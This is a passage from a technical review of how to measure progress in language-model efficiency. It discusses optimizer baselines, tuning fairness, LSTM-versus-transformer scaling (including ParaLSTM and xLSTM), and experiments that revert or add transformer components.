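Recent work on optimizers shows more directly how much a weak baseline can exaggerate progress. AdamW has long been the usual optimizer for language models, and many papers have reported new optimizers that train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues found that several of these papers had run AdamW with a learning rate from the 2020 GPT-3 recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, raising only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a speedup as most of the papers had reported for their new optimizers.

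They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal thoroughness. Starting from each optimizer's published settings, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped that much. They measured each alternative's speedup by how many more tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only 1.1 times as fast.

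They also found that loss curves can cross late in training, as the learning rate falls, so a comparison made partway through a run can give the wrong ranking. This is a concern for the MIT study, whose frontier includes points from the middle of runs.

Researchers disagree about whether the gains shrink with scale. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters for three of the newer optimizers, provided that the learning rate and weight decay are adjusted correctly for model width. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) tested their own optimizer on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. A tuned AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute, and the new optimizer's advantage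 grew with scale. The gains of some other new optimizers shrank with scale in their experiments, too.

The disagreement is hard to settle because the results look the same whether a method helps less at scale or its settings get further from their best values as models grow. The LSTM's flatter line is ambiguous in the same way, since the learning-rate rule may have suited narrow LSTMs better than wide ones.

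A setting that looks neutral, such as batch size, can decide the outcome of a comparison. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which researchers had for years considered unsuitable for transformers. SGD moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, while Adam also adapts the step size for each parameter separately. They trained a transformer of 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, with batches of 64, 256 or 1,024 passages, and tuned both optimizers. SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients) roughly matched Adam at the smallest batch size and fell further behind as batches grew. In small-batch runs with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, it did slightly better than Adam.

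Gundlach and colleagues tried these recommendations on their own small transformer. With batches of 64 passages, SGD needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW. The short runs may partly explain the remaining gap, since Srećković and colleagues found that SGD catches up as the number of steps increases. Gundlach and colleagues also trained SGD transformers at a range of sizes and found almost the same scaling exponent as with AdamW. However, the SGD runs were less stable, and batches larger than 128 were nearly impossible to scale.

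A researcher who had tested only large batches would have credited Adam with a much greater gain. That conclusion would have been partly justified, because developers have good reason to avoid small batches, which leave modern processors partly idle. Adam's advantage is small when measured in FLOP with a free choice of batch size, but much larger in hours on a large cluster.

Reusing someone else's published result as the baseline adds another source of error. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (Vysyaraju, Duvvuri et al., 2026) studied recipes that give different layers of an image classifier different learning rates. It compared gains over accuracies stored in a model library with gains over freshly retrained baselines. One apparent gain of 9.0 percentage points over the stored accuracy became a loss of 3.9 points against the retrained baseline. Across 19 models, only about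 a fifth of an apparent gain remained after retraining.

Selection explains much of the drop. Models that a search had selected for large gains had stored accuracies 12.8 points below their retrained accuracies, compared with an average difference of 1.4 points for models it had not selected. Searching for the biggest improvement over a stored result tends to find the weakest baseline. A retrained baseline also needs tuning. In a separate test with ConvNeXt, an image classifier, a layerwise recipe beat a retrained but untuned baseline by 3.4 points and fell 2.4 points short of a tuned one. The one-fifth figure comes from a single library and short training runs, so it is not a correction factor for language models.

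The same applies to current architectures. The experiments in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) covered 64 language models and included learning-rate searches for both the baselines and the new designs. The resulting standard 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's baseline, which used the same data and training budget. The paper also warns that careful tuning can nearly eliminate differences between architectures at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a scale typical of university research.

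### What counts as fair

Giving both designs the same number of trials is the easiest rule to apply, and Gundlach and colleagues followed it for the learning rate. The multiplier then reflects what a fixed amount of effort achieves with each design, so it counts ease of tuning as part of the progress. This is sensible for someone deciding which design to use. But the same number of trials can favor a design that has fewer settings to tune, or one whose search has already been narrowed by past experience. Card and colleagues doubted that any simple way existed to make such a comparison fair. The MIT study's transformer began with settings from Porian and colleagues' scaling experiments and a 2025 Stanford course, which drew on years of earlier runs not counted in any search budget.

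Someone interested in the architectures themselves would rather compare the best result each can achieve. No one can prove that a search has found the best settings, so the multiplier is provisional. It falls when someone trains a better LSTM and rises when someone trains a better transformer. A comparison with unequal tuning can still support a firm conclusion if the losing design was tuned more. In Card and colleagues' example, a new model that beats Melis and colleagues' LSTM after a much smaller search is better, but one that loses may only have needed more tuning. Researchers who want to make a strong claim that transformers are better should therefore give the LSTM the larger search.

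Historians of the field might prefer settings from the period, since knowledge of how to train a network is part of what has improved. In the dropout test, copying the 2017 values would have made the LSTM appear to need about eight times as much compute. But Melis and colleagues retuned dropout for each dataset, and a researcher who followed their method on C4 would very likely have turned it down or off. Following the tuning practice of the time therefore gives a better estimate of how much compute developers would have needed than copying the published values.

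Another option is to train the old design with everything researchers have learned since, which comes closest to isolating the effect of the architecture. But most of that knowledge comes from work on transformers, so it may suit the old design less well. A smooth learning-rate schedule may work for both, but researchers have spent much less time studying how to train large LSTMs.

The MIT study combines these standards. Its multiplier is a reasonable estimate of how much more compute a researcher would need today to train a plain one-layer LSTM with modest tuning. The gap to the best possible LSTM is probably smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

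A larger search would be feasible at this scale. Fifteen hundred runs of the widest LSTM, as many trials as Melis and colleagues used, would take about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or one four-thousandth of the compute used to train Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues are right that such searches become impractical for much larger models, but thorough searches at two or three small sizes that include a down-projection as an option would show whether better settings lower the LSTM's whole line or also make it steeper.

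## Other comparisons of recurrent networks with transformers

The MIT experiment covered small networks, one kind of LSTM and one set of tuning choices. Other researchers have compared recurrent networks with transformers on different data and at much larger sizes. They disagree about whether a new architecture can make loss fall faster with scale or only lower it at every scale without changing how fast it falls. In the largest recent runs, redesigned LSTMs have matched or beaten transformers.

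### Data exponents and compute exponents

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) measured how error falls as the training set grows. Theories had mostly predicted that error would be proportional to the number of examples raised to the power −0.5 or −1. The measured curves were also power laws, but their exponents varied between applications, and only experiments could determine them. Within one application, better architectures and optimizers shifted the curve without changing its exponent. Bansal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about machine translation in 2022, and Chen, Vegesna and colleagues still describe this as the conventional wisdom in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026). Tay and colleagues found some evidence against it in 2022: they compared ten architectures, and the best one changed with scale.

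The 2017 exponents describe how error falls with more data, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured how it falls with more compute. A common form of the scaling law connects the two by giving model size and data separate terms:

L = E + B·N^(−α) + G·D^(−β)

Here B and G are constants, α is the size exponent and β is the data exponent. When compute is 6ND, the best split between model size and data makes both terms shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α+β). Two designs with the same data exponent can therefore have different compute exponents. For example, if β is 0.3 for both, but α is 0.3 for one and 0.2 for the other, their compute exponents are 0.15 and 0.12. So the 2017 finding is compatible with the MIT result.

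In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) changed the data instead of the architecture. They trained two-layer transformers on ordinary web text and on simpler artificial text, which they generated with small transformers or by choosing each token based only on the previous one. The size exponent changed steadily with the complexity of the text, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5.

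The data exponent may depend mainly on the text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives a formula that predicts this exponent from measurable statistics of the training text, with no adjustable constants. The predictions closely match experiments on two collections of text. But those experiments used only GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers, so the match is no evidence that an LSTM would have the same exponent.

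### Early and late tokens in a passage

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. With equal numbers of non-embedding parameters, the LSTMs matched the transformers' loss on tokens early in the passage but had higher loss on later ones.

If LSTMs make poor use of distant tokens, the gap between them and transformers could grow with scale. In Kaplan and colleagues' transformers, loss fell as a power of the token's position in the passage, and the power was larger for larger models, so large transformers gained more from additional context than small ones did. Chen and colleagues interpret the result this way, attributing transformers' better size exponent to long contexts.

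This supports the concern that the MIT study's 128-token passages understate the transformer's advantage. But if LSTMs keep up on early tokens, it is somewhat surprising that they needed 14 times as much compute as transformers in that study at 10^17 FLOP.

Part of the answer may be that a network trained on short passages differs from one trained on long passages and tested on their opening tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also trained transformers on passages of only eight tokens. Even fairly small ones could beat the largest 1,024-token models on the very first tokens, because they could devote all their capacity to short-range patterns. A transformer trained on 128-token passages has a similar advantage over one trained on 1,024-token passages. The LSTMs that kept up on early tokens were compared with transformers that used some of their capacity for long-range patterns.

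Another difference is that Kaplan and colleagues compared networks with equal numbers of parameters outside the token table, while Gundlach and colleagues compared networks at equal compute. The widest LSTM in the MIT study had only about 1.2 million parameters outside its table. A transformer with the same total number of parameters would have had nearly 10 million outside its table, about eight times as many. According to Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law for transformers, loss is proportional to this number to the power −0.076, so a network with an eighth as many of these parameters would have about 17% higher loss. On the MIT study's fitted lines, the LSTM's total loss at 10^17 FLOP is about 15% higher than the transformer's.

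The agreement is rough, because Kaplan and colleagues' law describes transformers trained nearly to convergence on longer passages. Still, it suggests that much of the MIT gap could come from a small one-layer LSTM having so few parameters outside its token table, rather than from a weakness of recurrence itself.

Scaling experiments on short passages can still be useful. Barkeshli and colleagues used two-layer transformers and passages of 100 tokens to reproduce several of the main scaling results for language models. But they tested only transformers, and the slope of an LSTM's scaling curve could depend much more on passage length.

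### A comparison on speech

The closest counterpart to the MIT experiment is *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, in which Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and transformers at Amazon on up to 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands and queries. The networks received each second of sound as 100 slices of 64 numbers and learned to predict upcoming slices. Droppo and Elibol then fitted a compute-optimal frontier for each design, with the same irreducible loss for both.

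The scaling exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. Halving the reducible loss took about 64 times as much compute with the LSTM and 34 times as much with the transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but its loss fell more slowly as compute increased, so the transformer would eventually overtake it.

With these exponents, the transformer's multiplier grows by a factor of about 1.4 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, compared with 1.9 for the MIT lines. The absolute exponents are not comparable because the two experiments used different data and error measures, but the transformer's line is steeper in both.

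The speech result also makes it less likely that the token table alone explains the difference in slope in the MIT experiment, where widening the LSTM mostly enlarged that table. Speech networks take in measurements of sound instead of tokens, so they have no such table, but the LSTM's line was still flatter.

Droppo and Elibol's LSTMs were also more modern than those in the MIT study. They had several layers, with layer normalization (rescaling that keeps the network's values in a steady range) and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. Even with these additions, the LSTM's line was less steep than the transformer's.

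However, Droppo and Elibol describe only one learning-rate schedule for all their models. The difference between the two exponents amounts to about 15% of the reducible loss over a hundredfold range of compute. Some of that difference could arise because the tuning suited large LSTMs less well than small ones.

### Training an LSTM in parallel

Researchers have trained few large LSTMs because an LSTM has to process tokens one at a time. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) at Apple found a way to avoid this and trained variants of the LSTM with up to 7 billion parameters. They also trained variants of the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM with two gates and a single state.

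A recurrent network computes each state from the previous state and the current token:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

Usually the computer works through these equations in order. Danieli and colleagues instead treat a whole passage as one system of equations and solve for all the states at once with Newton's method, which starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it. The first guess for each state is f(0, x_t), the state the network would reach if it had seen only that token. These guesses are wrong, and the error at each position is

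r_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t) − h_t

Newton's method estimates the correction δ_t needed at each position by treating f as a straight line near the current guess:

δ_t = J_t·δ_(t−1) + r_t

J_t is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in each element of the old state affects each element of the new one. Each correction still depends on the one before it, but the dependence is now linear, and a computer can merge linear steps before computing their inputs. For example, multiplying by 2 and adding 3, then multiplying by 5 and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 10 and adding 16. Processors can therefore merge neighboring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This procedure, called a parallel scan, takes 11 rounds for the 2,048-token passages in Danieli and colleagues' training runs.

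After each set of corrections, the method recomputes the errors and Jacobians and repeats the process. Three repetitions were enough for the recurrent networks in the study, although other designs could need more. The resulting states are almost exactly the same as those from a token-by-token calculation, and the parallel version was up to 665 times as fast.

Newton's method therefore leaves the network unchanged, but making it practical required a different LSTM. For a state of 4,096 numbers, full Jacobians at 2,048 positions would have about 34 billion entries per layer, and merging two steps would require multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Danieli and colleagues avoided this by making the matrices that act on the previous state diagonal. Each element of a gate in their version, ParaLSTM, depends only on the matching elements of the previous state, whereas in an ordinary LSTM it can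 depend on every element of the previous hidden state. A wide cell then becomes many separate one-number cells, and information passes between them only in other layers.

The researchers also merged the input and forget gates, so the network adds new content exactly to the extent that it discards the old. In *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024) simplified the cell further. They removed the previous state from the gates, and they dropped the output gate and the functions that limit the size of the state. The resulting "minLSTM" is a linear recurrence, so it needs only a parallel scan, without Newton iterations. It has about 38% of an LSTM's parameters when the input and state have equal width.

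The network around the cell changed at least as much. Danieli and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 24 or 32 layers and replaced attention with their recurrent cells, keeping the feed-forward layers and residual connections. They then added parts from Mamba, a recent recurrent design whose state changes linearly from token to token. These included a short convolution, which mixes each token with a few earlier ones before the recurrent step, and a gate on the cell's output.

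### Results up to 7 billion parameters

Danieli and colleagues compared ParaLSTM and the equivalent GRU with a transformer and with Mamba2, a later version of Mamba. At each size, they trained all four designs on the same number of tokens, close to the amount Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. The table gives each design's perplexity, where lower is better.

| Design | 400 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.9 billion | 7 billion |
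|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 16.49 | 12.26 | 10.13 | 8.62 |
| ParaLSTM | 18.40 | 13.11 | 10.87 | 9.16 |
| ParaGRU | 18.56 | 13.20 | 10.92 | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 17.00 | 12.90 | 10.97 | 9.55 |

The transformer had a lower loss than ParaLSTM at the two smaller sizes and a higher loss at the two larger ones. At 400 million parameters, ParaLSTM would have needed about 1.7 times as much compute to match the transformer. At 7 billion, the transformer would have needed about 1.7 times as much to match ParaLSTM. These are rough estimates based on the slopes of the losses between neighboring sizes, with the 6ND rule for compute.

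These runs used between about 3 × 10^19 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Extrapolating the MIT lines over the same range implies that a plain LSTM would need from about 60 to almost 300 times as much compute as a transformer. ParaLSTM and a plain LSTM must therefore scale very differently, unless the MIT lines bend well before this range.

ParaLSTM's advantage over the transformer is less certain than its large improvement over a plain LSTM. Danieli and colleagues tried three learning rates and three values of weight decay for each design and size, and they noted that the recurrent networks trained more smoothly than the baselines at 7 billion parameters. A better-tuned transformer might have beaten ParaLSTM. The transformer also lacked the convolution and extra gate, which might have helped it.

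Matching parameters and tokens only roughly matches compute, because attention and Newton's method each add operations that the 6ND rule leaves out. At 7 billion parameters, a ParaLSTM training step took about 38% longer than a transformer step. ParaLSTM had lower perplexity than the transformer but did worse on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, where it answered 57.7% of the questions correctly after seeing five examples, compared with the transformer's 61.5%.

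### Parallel scaling lines for xLSTM

Perplexities at four sizes give only a rough estimate of a slope. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling laws to 672 training runs of transformers and xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained with 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. All the recurrent cells in this version of xLSTM have gates that ignore the previous hidden state, so they can train in parallel. The cells alternate with feed-forward layers, as attention does in a transformer.

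xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every compute level tested, and their lines of loss against compute were nearly parallel. The exponents were 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.047 to 0.050 for the transformer, depending on the number of training tokens per parameter.

These exponents look much smaller than the MIT study's 0.093 for a transformer, but Beck and colleagues fitted them without subtracting an irreducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that this can make exponents look less than half as large as they are. If a is the exponent, L the total loss and E the irreducible loss, a fit to the total loss measures a·(L − E)/L instead of a. At 10^17 FLOP, this would reduce the MIT exponents to about 0.05 for the transformer and 0.04 for the LSTM. Compared this way, xLSTM's exponent is much closer to the transformer's than the plain LSTM's was. Not subtracting the irreducible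 loss also lowers the apparent exponent slightly more for the design with the lower loss, which might explain some of the small remaining difference.

Some of xLSTM's lead comes from the length of the passages. Most of the runs used 8,192 tokens, and the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the passage length, while the compute needed for xLSTM's recurrence grows only in proportion to it. Beck and colleagues counted these operations instead of using the 6ND rule. They found that the best xLSTM for a given compute budget had more parameters than the best transformer, and that compute-optimal models of both designs had similar losses when they had the same number of parameters. The recurrent step uses less compute, which leaves more for a larger network. xLSTM's lead grew with passage length, but it was still ahead at 2,048 tokens, the shortest length they tried.

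The tuning may have favored xLSTM. Both designs used a training recipe derived from one for an earlier 7-billion-parameter xLSTM, and several of the researchers, including LSTM co-inventor Hochreiter, work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM. However, the transformer's best size grew with compute at almost exactly the rate that Porian and colleagues had found independently, which supports its use as a baseline. Any remaining bias would affect the slopes only if it varied with scale.

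### Changing the exponent within transformers

Results on transformers also challenge the conventional wisdom about scaling exponents. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate scaling law and training recipe for each of several modified transformers, because scaling hyperparameters poorly can itself make the loss fall more slowly with compute. They found that some changes to the architecture made the loss fall faster.

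Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so later layers have less and less influence on the sum. In one very simple change, Chen and colleagues rescaled this total at a few points in the network, each time adding back the output of an early group of layers. The change left the number of parameters and operations the same, but a standard transformer needed 1.25 times as much compute to match the modified one at 10^20 FLOP, and this multiplier increased with scale.

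Making the network deeper partway through training had a larger effect, with a multiplier of 1.55 at the same budget. To test the fitted laws, the researchers trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model of this kind, using eight times the largest compute in the fit. Its loss matched the predicted curve, and its multiplier was 1.8. They project a multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP.

These gains grow slowly, from 1.8 to 2.7 over almost four orders of magnitude of compute, or about 11% for every tenfold increase. The MIT lines imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase. Chen and colleagues' result makes it more plausible that architecture can change an exponent, but a change as large as the one in the MIT study would be unusual. Their simplest modification changes only how layers connect, which is also one of the main differences between a plain LSTM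 and the recent recurrent networks.

### Recurrence or the surrounding design

The large runs are consistent with the measurements of Gundlach and colleagues, because a plain one-layer LSTM can fall further behind transformers as compute grows while a deep recurrent network with modern connections keeps up. But the runs do contradict the idea that recurrence itself must make a network scale badly, at least for text in passages of a few thousand tokens. If the MIT multiplier is right, much of it probably comes from parts of the transformer other than attention, such as its many layers, residual connections and feed-forward networks.

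ParaLSTM and xLSTM cannot prove this, because both changed the cell as well as the design around it. Simplifying a cell could weaken it, but could also make training more stable or leave more compute for other layers. Feng and colleagues point out that in earlier xLSTM experiments, a version whose gates ignored the previous hidden state did about as well as versions that kept this connection, and sometimes better. The surrounding design is therefore the more likely source of the improvement. The speech experiment is a reason for caution, since Droppo and Elibol's LSTMs had residual connections and normalization and still scaled worse than transformers. Those LSTMs had no feed-forward layers between the recurrent ones.

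A modified LSTM is also the wrong baseline for measuring historical progress. Developers in 2017 had neither Mamba's components nor a practical way to train billions of parameters in a recurrent network, so ParaLSTM benefits from methods whose value such a study would measure. Using it as the old design would give a multiplier near 1, wrongly suggesting that language models had hardly become more efficient since LSTMs were standard. A plain LSTM is better for estimating how much methods have improved overall, and ParaLSTM for estimating how much of that improvement required attention.

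To separate the cell from its surroundings, researchers could train a plain LSTM alongside three versions of one modern network. The first version would contain the original LSTM cell, the second the diagonal cell and the third attention, and all three would have the same feed-forward layers, convolution and gates. Each comparison would then isolate one change:

| Networks to compare | What the difference measures |
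|---|---|
| Plain LSTM and modern network with the original LSTM cell | The surrounding design |
| Modern networks with the original and diagonal cells | The simplification of the cell |
| Modern networks with the original LSTM cell and attention | Attention instead of recurrence |

The original cell would have to run one token at a time, because Newton's method takes too much computation with its full Jacobians. That would be slow but feasible at the scale of the MIT study. Each network would need its own tuning at several sizes, over at least a hundredfold range of compute. Training on passages of both 128 and 1,024 tokens and recording the loss at each position would also show how much of any difference in slope comes from the use of distant text. If the original LSTM cell scaled as well as attention inside the modern network, the surrounding design would explain the LSTM's flatter line.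 If its line was still flatter and the diagonal cell's was not, the cell would be the cause.

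## Putting old components back into a transformer

Today's transformers differ in many small ways from the 2017 original. To measure what one change contributes, a researcher can swap a single component of a modern transformer for its older counterpart (a reversion), retrain the network and compare how much compute the two versions need to reach the same loss. The ratio of the two compute amounts is the component's multiplier.

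Gundlach and colleagues ran such tests on a Modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They trained each version on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP by the 6ND rule, and tried at least three learning rates. They then compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

### What the components do

In older transformers, the feed-forward network after attention in each layer uses GeLU, a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through and pushes negative ones toward zero. SwiGLU computes two lists of numbers from the same input, applies a similar function to one, and multiplies the lists entry by entry, so one list controls how much of the other gets through. SwiGLU needs an extra matrix, and Gundlach and colleagues accounted for the added parameters.

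The original transformer encoded word order by adding a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each token's list of numbers. Rotary encoding instead rotates the queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. If a query at position m turns by mθ and a key at position n turns by nθ, how strongly they match depends on their content and on (m − n)θ, so attention can use the distance between the two tokens directly.

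The 2017 design normalized the network's values after each attention or feed-forward step, and modern designs normalize them before it. If x is the input to a step and F is the attention or feed-forward operation, the two versions are

Older: x_new = Norm(x + F(x))

Modern: x_new = x + F(Norm(x))

In the modern version, x passes through unchanged, which gives signals and errors a direct path through a deep network. The normalization formula has also changed from LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, to RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

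| Modern choice | Older choice | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary positions | Sinusoidal positions | 1.44 |
| Normalization before each step | Normalization after each step | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Linear or inverse-square-root schedule | under 1.05 |
| AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |

The SGD figure depends on the small batches that suit that optimizer. AdamW had almost no advantage over the original Adam.

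Most of these multipliers correspond to small differences in loss. On the Modern Transformer's fitted line, a multiplier of 1.09 at this compute corresponds to a difference of about 0.03 in a loss of 5.3, and even 1.87 corresponds to only about 0.19. A slightly wrong learning rate could account for the smaller gains, so the ranking of the largest gains is more reliable than the exact values.

Estimates from other experiments vary. For rotary encoding, Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found a gain of 10% to 30%, and they expect the benefit to depend on passage length. They also found that papers introducing a new component usually report considerably larger gains than later comparisons do.

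### Four reversions at once

The Retro Transformer combines four of these reversions: GeLU, sinusoidal positions, LayerNorm after each step and an inverse-square-root schedule. Everything else matches the Modern Transformer, including AdamW, GPT-2's tokenizer, the single token table for input and output, and the absence of dropout. The design is therefore only partly old, and it differs from the 2017 model, which was built for translation.

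If the components contributed independently, the combined gain would be the product of their multipliers. The four architectural components in the table give 1.17 × 1.44 × 1.87 × 1.09, or about 3.4, and the small gain from the schedule brings the prediction to 3.55. The measured gain from the Retro to the Modern Transformer was only 1.33.

The prediction was also too high for the whole path from the LSTM to the Modern Transformer. Multiplying the component gains by the gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer predicts a total gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. This adds little new evidence, because the predicted and measured gains both include the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. The two predictions are too high by almost the same factor because they include the same four components.

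Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing the transformer to a car. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Someone who tested each old part this way would count some of the same incompatibility more than once. Similarly, an old normalization scheme might do more harm in a network whose other components suit the new one.

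An invented example with two components, A and B, shows how this affects the arithmetic:

| Network | Compute needed for a fixed loss |
|---|---|
| A and B both modern | 1 |
| Only A modern | 2 |
| Only B modern | 2 |
| Neither modern | 2.5 |

Undoing either change in the modern network doubles the compute, so the two reversions imply a combined gain of 4, but the true gain is 2.5. A researcher who started with the old network and added each modern component separately would underestimate the gain instead. Each addition would reduce the compute from 2.5 to 2, a gain of 1.25, so the predicted total would be only about 1.6. Reversions therefore overstate the combined value of components that work best together, and additions understate it. When two components do the same job, the errors are reversed.

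### How large is the shortfall?

The figure of 1.33 is much less certain than it looks because it is extrapolated from the fitted scaling lines. These reach a loss of 5.3 at about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the lowest compute used in the fits. With the published, rounded coefficients, the two lines nearly coincide there. The single-component multipliers, by contrast, come from training runs at about this compute.

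In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues report that using individual training curves gives a gain of 2.7 from the Retro to the Modern Transformer and 5.9 from the LSTM to the Modern Transformer. The gain of 2.7 is about a quarter below the predicted 3.55, whereas the earlier estimate was almost two-thirds below it. The new figures also imply a gain of about 2.2 (5.9 / 2.7) from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. Multiplying that by 3.55 gives a predicted gain of about 7.8 for the whole path, which is much closer to the measured 5.9 than the earlier prediction of 21.7 was to the measured 7.9.

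Differences in training might explain part of the remaining gap. The scaling runs used 40 tokens per parameter instead of 20 and set their learning rates by a different procedure. The Retro Transformer also uses LayerNorm after each step, but the single reversions included only RMSNorm after each step and LayerNorm before it. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that the gains overlap somewhat, but weak evidence that most of the predicted gain disappears.

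Other experiments have found milder interactions. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five newer changes in a model with 51 million parameters, including the Muon optimizer, extra normalization and a hybrid design that replaces most attention layers with recurrent ones. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations twice each. Each change's effect is averaged over many combinations of the others, so it does not depend on a single starting network.

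The reductions in loss from individual components were mostly additive. For small reductions, this roughly supports the usual assumption that compute multipliers can be multiplied together. But the interactions were large enough to matter for individual components. Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 on average without the recurrent layers and 0.038 with them, although the difference could be due to a three-way interaction that the experimental design cannot separate out. Adding a gate to the attention layers lowered the plain baseline's loss by 0.019 but had almost no effect on average across the combinations.

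*IMU-1* (2026) reports adding four changes to a small language model, first one at a time and then all together. The separate reductions in loss sum to 0.047, and the combined reduction was 0.053. The apparent conflict with Gundlach and colleagues would arise if the components work best together, since Gundlach and colleagues removed components and *IMU-1* added them. The difference of 0.006 may also be chance, because Sengupta found a standard deviation of 0.0036 between repeated runs, and this comparison combines the noise from six runs.

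Some components depend strongly on each other. In the image model of *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners* (2025), training with SwiGLU was unstable without QK-Norm, which normalizes the queries and keys before attention compares them. The model either failed to converge or needed a much lower learning rate. Testing that model without QK-Norm would make the normalization seem extremely valuable, although a model with GeLU might hardly need it.

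A complete test of the four Retro components would train all 16 combinations at 3.6 million parameters, with three learning rates each. This would take about 7.5 × 10^16 FLOP, less than half the compute used to train the largest transformer in the MIT scaling experiment. The results would show which components interact and whether the true combined gain is closer to 1.33 or 3.55.

### Adding components at two model sizes

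Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) worked in the other direction, adding components to a plainer network in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They used nanoGPT, a compact open-source version of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and trained every version for 50,000 steps. For a component that helped, they calculated the multiplier by dividing 50,000 by the number of steps the network with that component needed to match the baseline's final loss.

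Some components never reached that loss. For those, the researchers compared how many steps the baseline and the modified network took to reach the component's own best loss. Multipliers above and below 1 are therefore measured at different losses.

The researchers wanted to separate changes that help at every scale, which they called compute-independent, from those that help mainly in large models. They expected the first group to include layer normalization, rotary positions and FlashAttention. FlashAttention computes ordinary attention in small pieces, so the processor spends less time moving data to and from memory. The second group consisted of multi-query attention, in which all the parallel attention units in a layer share one set of keys and values, and sparse attention, in which each token can attend to only some of the earlier ones.

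| Change | Multiplier at 50 million parameters | Multiplier at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The three compute-independent changes kept nearly all of their separate gains when combined. Multiplying those gains predicts a combined gain of 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, only about 5% and 7% above the measured values. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention, so its multiplier should be 1, but it came out at 1.06 in the smaller model. An error of that size could account for nearly all of the difference.

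The combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so the label "compute-independent" describes these measurements poorly. However, Sanderson and colleagues trained both sizes for the same number of steps, which gave the larger model less training per parameter. The gain might have shrunk less if each size had trained for a suitable length of time. Two sizes are also too few to establish a trend.

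The two attention variants clearly hurt the smaller model, and by either measure they did better in the larger one. But their results at 110 million parameters are inconsistent. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, far below the baseline's 3.542, and multi-query attention reached 3.535. By the researchers' definition, both multipliers should therefore be above 1, but the reported values are below 1. The experiment supports the idea that a change can look bad in a small model and improve with size, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how fast it improves.

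### Modifications that did not transfer

The components in these tests were already in wide use, which is unusual for published improvements to the transformer. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why so few had caught on. They rebuilt dozens of them in one code library at Google and trained each on about 34 billion tokens of web text. Their baseline had 223 million parameters and already applied normalization before each sublayer.

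Most of the modifications did not help. Those that did were usually small changes, made the model larger or slower, or came from the same code library. Among the successes, SwiGLU lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789, and RMSNorm lowered it to 1.821 while running about 5% faster. In shorter runs repeated five times, SwiGLU's advantage was more than ten times the baseline's standard deviation.

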